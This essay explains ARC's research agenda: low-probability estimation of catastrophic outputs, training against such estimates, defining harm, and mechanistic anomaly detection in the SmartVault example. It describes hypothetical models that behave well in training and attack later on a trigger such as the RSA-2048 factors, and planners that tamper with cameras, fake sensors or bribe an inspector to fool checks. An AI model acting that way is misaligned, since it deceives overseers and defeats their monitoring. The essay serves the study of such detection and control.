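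*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to do better than plain random sampling on small language models. One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the rare output, samples heavily around them and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. If one input in 10,000 belongs to a suspicious family, and 1% of the inputs in that family cause a failure, a few thousand runs within the family are enough to show that the overall failure rate is at least one in a million. The other approach, inspired by ARC's ideas about explanation, fits a probability distribution to the model's activations and extrapolates it to the rare event.

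According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the extrapolation methods did better than plain sampling but no better than methods that searched for bad inputs. Matolcsi counts this as a negative result for ARC, though an early one. Searching can't help, however, if nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. ARC's later result on rare events in random networks, which appeared after Matolcsi wrote, is more encouraging, but those networks were untrained.

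*Low Probability Estimation* shows how far there is to go by asking how likely ChatGPT is to write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you" when its prompt is ten random dictionary words. It says that a story can reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and that there is no apparent method for adding up their probabilities.

Real inputs make the problem worse. In another of his examples, an explanation shows that a model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind at once. As with the three conditions in ARC's hypothetical catastrophe, the estimate depends heavily on whether these properties are independent. Here, that depends on how people write, which can't be determined from the model's internals.

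ARC answers that if the model has learned how these properties go together, the estimator should have that information too, and if not, nobody can expect the estimator to do better. Matolcsi thinks this is reasonable but greatly reduces the estimate's everyday value, because a model usually hasn't learned how often some odd prompt will make it misbehave. The answer works better for a model that is waiting for a good moment to attack, since it has a reason to work out how often that moment will come.

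### Training against very small numbers

A developer could also use the estimate only as a training signal, without applying it to real inputs. An attacker, perhaps another AI system, would search for distributions of inputs on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, and training would then push that probability down. The attacker's task is easier than finding an actual input that makes the model misbehave, because it only has to describe a kind of situation. Matolcsi likes the idea in simpler forms, but he doubts that an attacker could describe realistic enough situations, and he warns that training might exploit errors in the estimate instead of making the model safer.

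An old example of Christiano's shows a further difficulty. RSA-2048 is a published number of 617 digits that is the product of two primes, and nobody has been able to find them. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees those primes, and then attacks. It can check them with one multiplication, and it expects that humanity will eventually have enough computing power to find them. Let $p$ be the chance that an input contains the primes and $q$ the chance that the model attacks when it sees them. The probability of catastrophe is $pq$, and its slope with respect to $q$ is

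$$\frac{\partial (pq)}{\partial q} = p$$

A random 1,024-bit input has about a $10^{-308}$ chance of being one particular prime factor. Even with a perfect estimate, training would therefore have almost no tendency to lower $q$.

The slope would be 1 if the estimator could output $q$ directly, as the chance of an attack *given* that the input contains the primes. That condition is easy to state, but nobody can produce an example of it, so it suits a method that doesn't rely on examples. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC is trying to define a loss that covers behaviour under conditions nobody can create in the laboratory. But somebody or something still has to choose the right condition from an enormous number of possibilities. In 2025 Matolcsi wrote that ARC acknowledged this problem and that he knew of no proposed solution.

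### What counts as harm

So far, we have assumed that the test $C$ is available. Winer says that ARC needs a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or the states of the world they lead to. The function can be slow and impractical, but it has to exist. No short list of rules captures what people value. In one plan he describes, the AI defers to the user's future self on questions that the user can't yet answer. In another, it follows its best guess at what an idealised version of the user would want.

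Both plans have to reward the AI for making the world better, as the user eventually judges it, without also rewarding it for influencing that judgement. Winer considers this a real technical problem and the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. He doesn't expect ARC to be able to test any solution for years.

In the SmartVault example, suppose $C$ returns 1 when the predicted footage shows an empty pedestal. A plan that puts a fake picture in front of the camera then has a very low probability of catastrophe as $C$ defines it, and a perfect estimator will output that low probability. Training the planner against this estimate would encourage it to tamper with the camera.

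### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

ARC's proposed answer to camera tampering is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano set out in late 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The developer collects cases in which the diamond appears on camera and nobody has tampered with anything. An algorithm then finds an explanation for why the predictor's output shows a diamond in those cases, such as light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new plan also leads to footage of a diamond, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation applies. It doesn't apply if a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, because the picture then stays the same only because somebody built the replica to match.

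The training cases may contain a little undetected tampering, so the algorithm has to allow for some bad reasons in the explanation. Suppose the diamond appears 95% of the time because nobody tries to steal it, 4.9999% of the time because a lock stops a thief, and 0.0001% of the time because somebody tampers with the camera. The developer is confident that bad reasons account for less than 0.001% of cases, so any set of reasons that covers at least 99.999% could contain all the good reasons and no bad ones. The algorithm accepts a new case only if every such set explains it. It accepts a case in which the lock stops a thief, because no set can reach 99.999% without the lock. It rejects a case of tampering, because the other two reasons cover 99.9999% on their own.

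The same rule also rejects good plans that are new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, the explanation doesn't need to include any defence, so the algorithm will flag a successful defence just as it flags a fake picture. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines an AI that protects the diamond by shooting down a thief's swarm of tiny robots. His colleagues expected false alarms only in cases about as strange as this, but he suspected that a new type of drill might be enough to trigger one.

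Christiano suggested using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops a thief, both sensors look normal because the diamond is safe. A thief who takes the diamond has to fake each reading. The algorithm would look for an explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading in the new case and for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors in training, but for as little as possible of their agreement in the new case. A clever defence affects both sensors only by keeping the diamond safe, and the training data already ties the diamond's safety to both readings, so any explanation that meets the first two conditions also accounts for the agreement in the new case. With tampering, an explanation can include the two fakes as separate events without accounting for the agreement, so the algorithm would flag the case.

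A later idea relies on the fact that partial tampering can make sensors disagree. If we delete some of the actions in a dishonest plan, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. Doing the same to an honest plan may let the thief take the diamond, but every sensor will show that it is gone. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion possible subsets, so the algorithm would need a good way to search them. Matolcsi thinks this is probably feasible. He is more worried about cases in which the thief also tampers with cameras. If an honest AI defends all the cameras and we delete half of its defences, the sensors will disagree and the honest plan will look dishonest.

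Mechanistic anomaly detection could also in principle expose a model that behaves well in training and attacks later, because the attack would come from a different mechanism. Matolcsi questions this too, because a model that always does whatever best serves its long-term power would behave well in training and attack later for the same reason.

Some of these ideas can be tested experimentally. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from those in training. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and evaluation methods. ARC had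 suggested another test, based on the Game of Life. Two sensors fire 200 steps apart, usually because one glider has passed both, and the detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders happened to set them off with the same timing.

ARC also studied an easier problem, in which a fast, untrusted model learns to do the same task as a slow, trusted one, and an anomaly is any case where their answers differ. Matolcsi saw no way to make progress even on this problem. For example, the fast model might be a strong chess network and the slow one a program that searches every possible continuation. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine how to match parts of the network to parts of the search.

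Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the plan meant to deal with tampered cameras, is among the least developed. In 2026 Winer wrote that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't say how it would work. *MAD Agenda*, by a researcher outside ARC, tries to supply some conjectures. Many of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic about the idea, but ARC has mostly set it aside while working on explaining why models get a low loss.

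### Numbers instead of reasons

ARC's explanations would be unreadable, so an overseer would learn from them only by asking for estimates, such as the chess program's chance of winning, which falls when the program isn't trying. Christiano says the overseer could also look for changes that would raise that estimate, or for positions that break an assumption that the program's good play depends on.

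Nobody could learn chess from such an explanation, but someone who already knew the rules could use it to estimate how often the program would attempt an illegal move, and should get a better estimate than by sampling. As a first target, Christiano suggested estimating the chance that White wins from a given position if both sides move at random, which involves no neural network. He thinks this is probably very tractable. He guesses that explaining why a real chess engine's evaluation network predicts the winner would be about halfway to explaining a language model.

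To detect a takeover attempt, the overseer would ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong. Christiano expects that probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless no investigation would reveal the attempt. The overseer could then ask what people would find if they first shut down every AI and then investigated at the most revealing moment. He thinks answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, though he calls it "far from bulletproof".

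One reader objected that no analysis of a model could be enough, because alignment is a relation between the model, the people it serves, what they meant and what happens in the world. Whether an employee did what a manager wanted, for example, depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, whom the work affected and whether there was time to ask. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, and the computation may be the same in both. On this view, somebody outside the model has to decide which differences matter, and a formal definition of catastrophe only hides that decision.

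This seems right in general, and ARC largely accepts it by listing a definition of good behaviour as a separate ingredient of its plan. The reader also granted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system took an irreversible step without asking. Whether a diamond is in a vault is also a narrower question, since it has a definite answer that doesn't depend on what the owner meant.

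The owner could therefore ask about something people can observe. If the owner switched off every AI tomorrow and entered the vault with a jeweller, how likely would the jeweller be to identify the original diamond? In the earlier example, plans A and B both had a 99% chance of producing footage of a diamond. A working estimator would give plan A about 99% on the new question and plan B about zero, because the diamond is gone in every version of plan B. The owner would then have good reason to reject plan B, even without learning anything about the fake picture.

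A planner that selects for a high score on this question may find a replica good enough to fool the jeweller, or a way to bribe them. The estimator would then correctly predict the jeweller's verdict but still miss the theft, much as a human simulator does. To ask about the diamond itself, ARC would have to define it as whatever normally causes the footage, the weight on the pressure plate and the jeweller's verdict. Christiano has some ideas about why such a definition should work, but he says they are far from complete.
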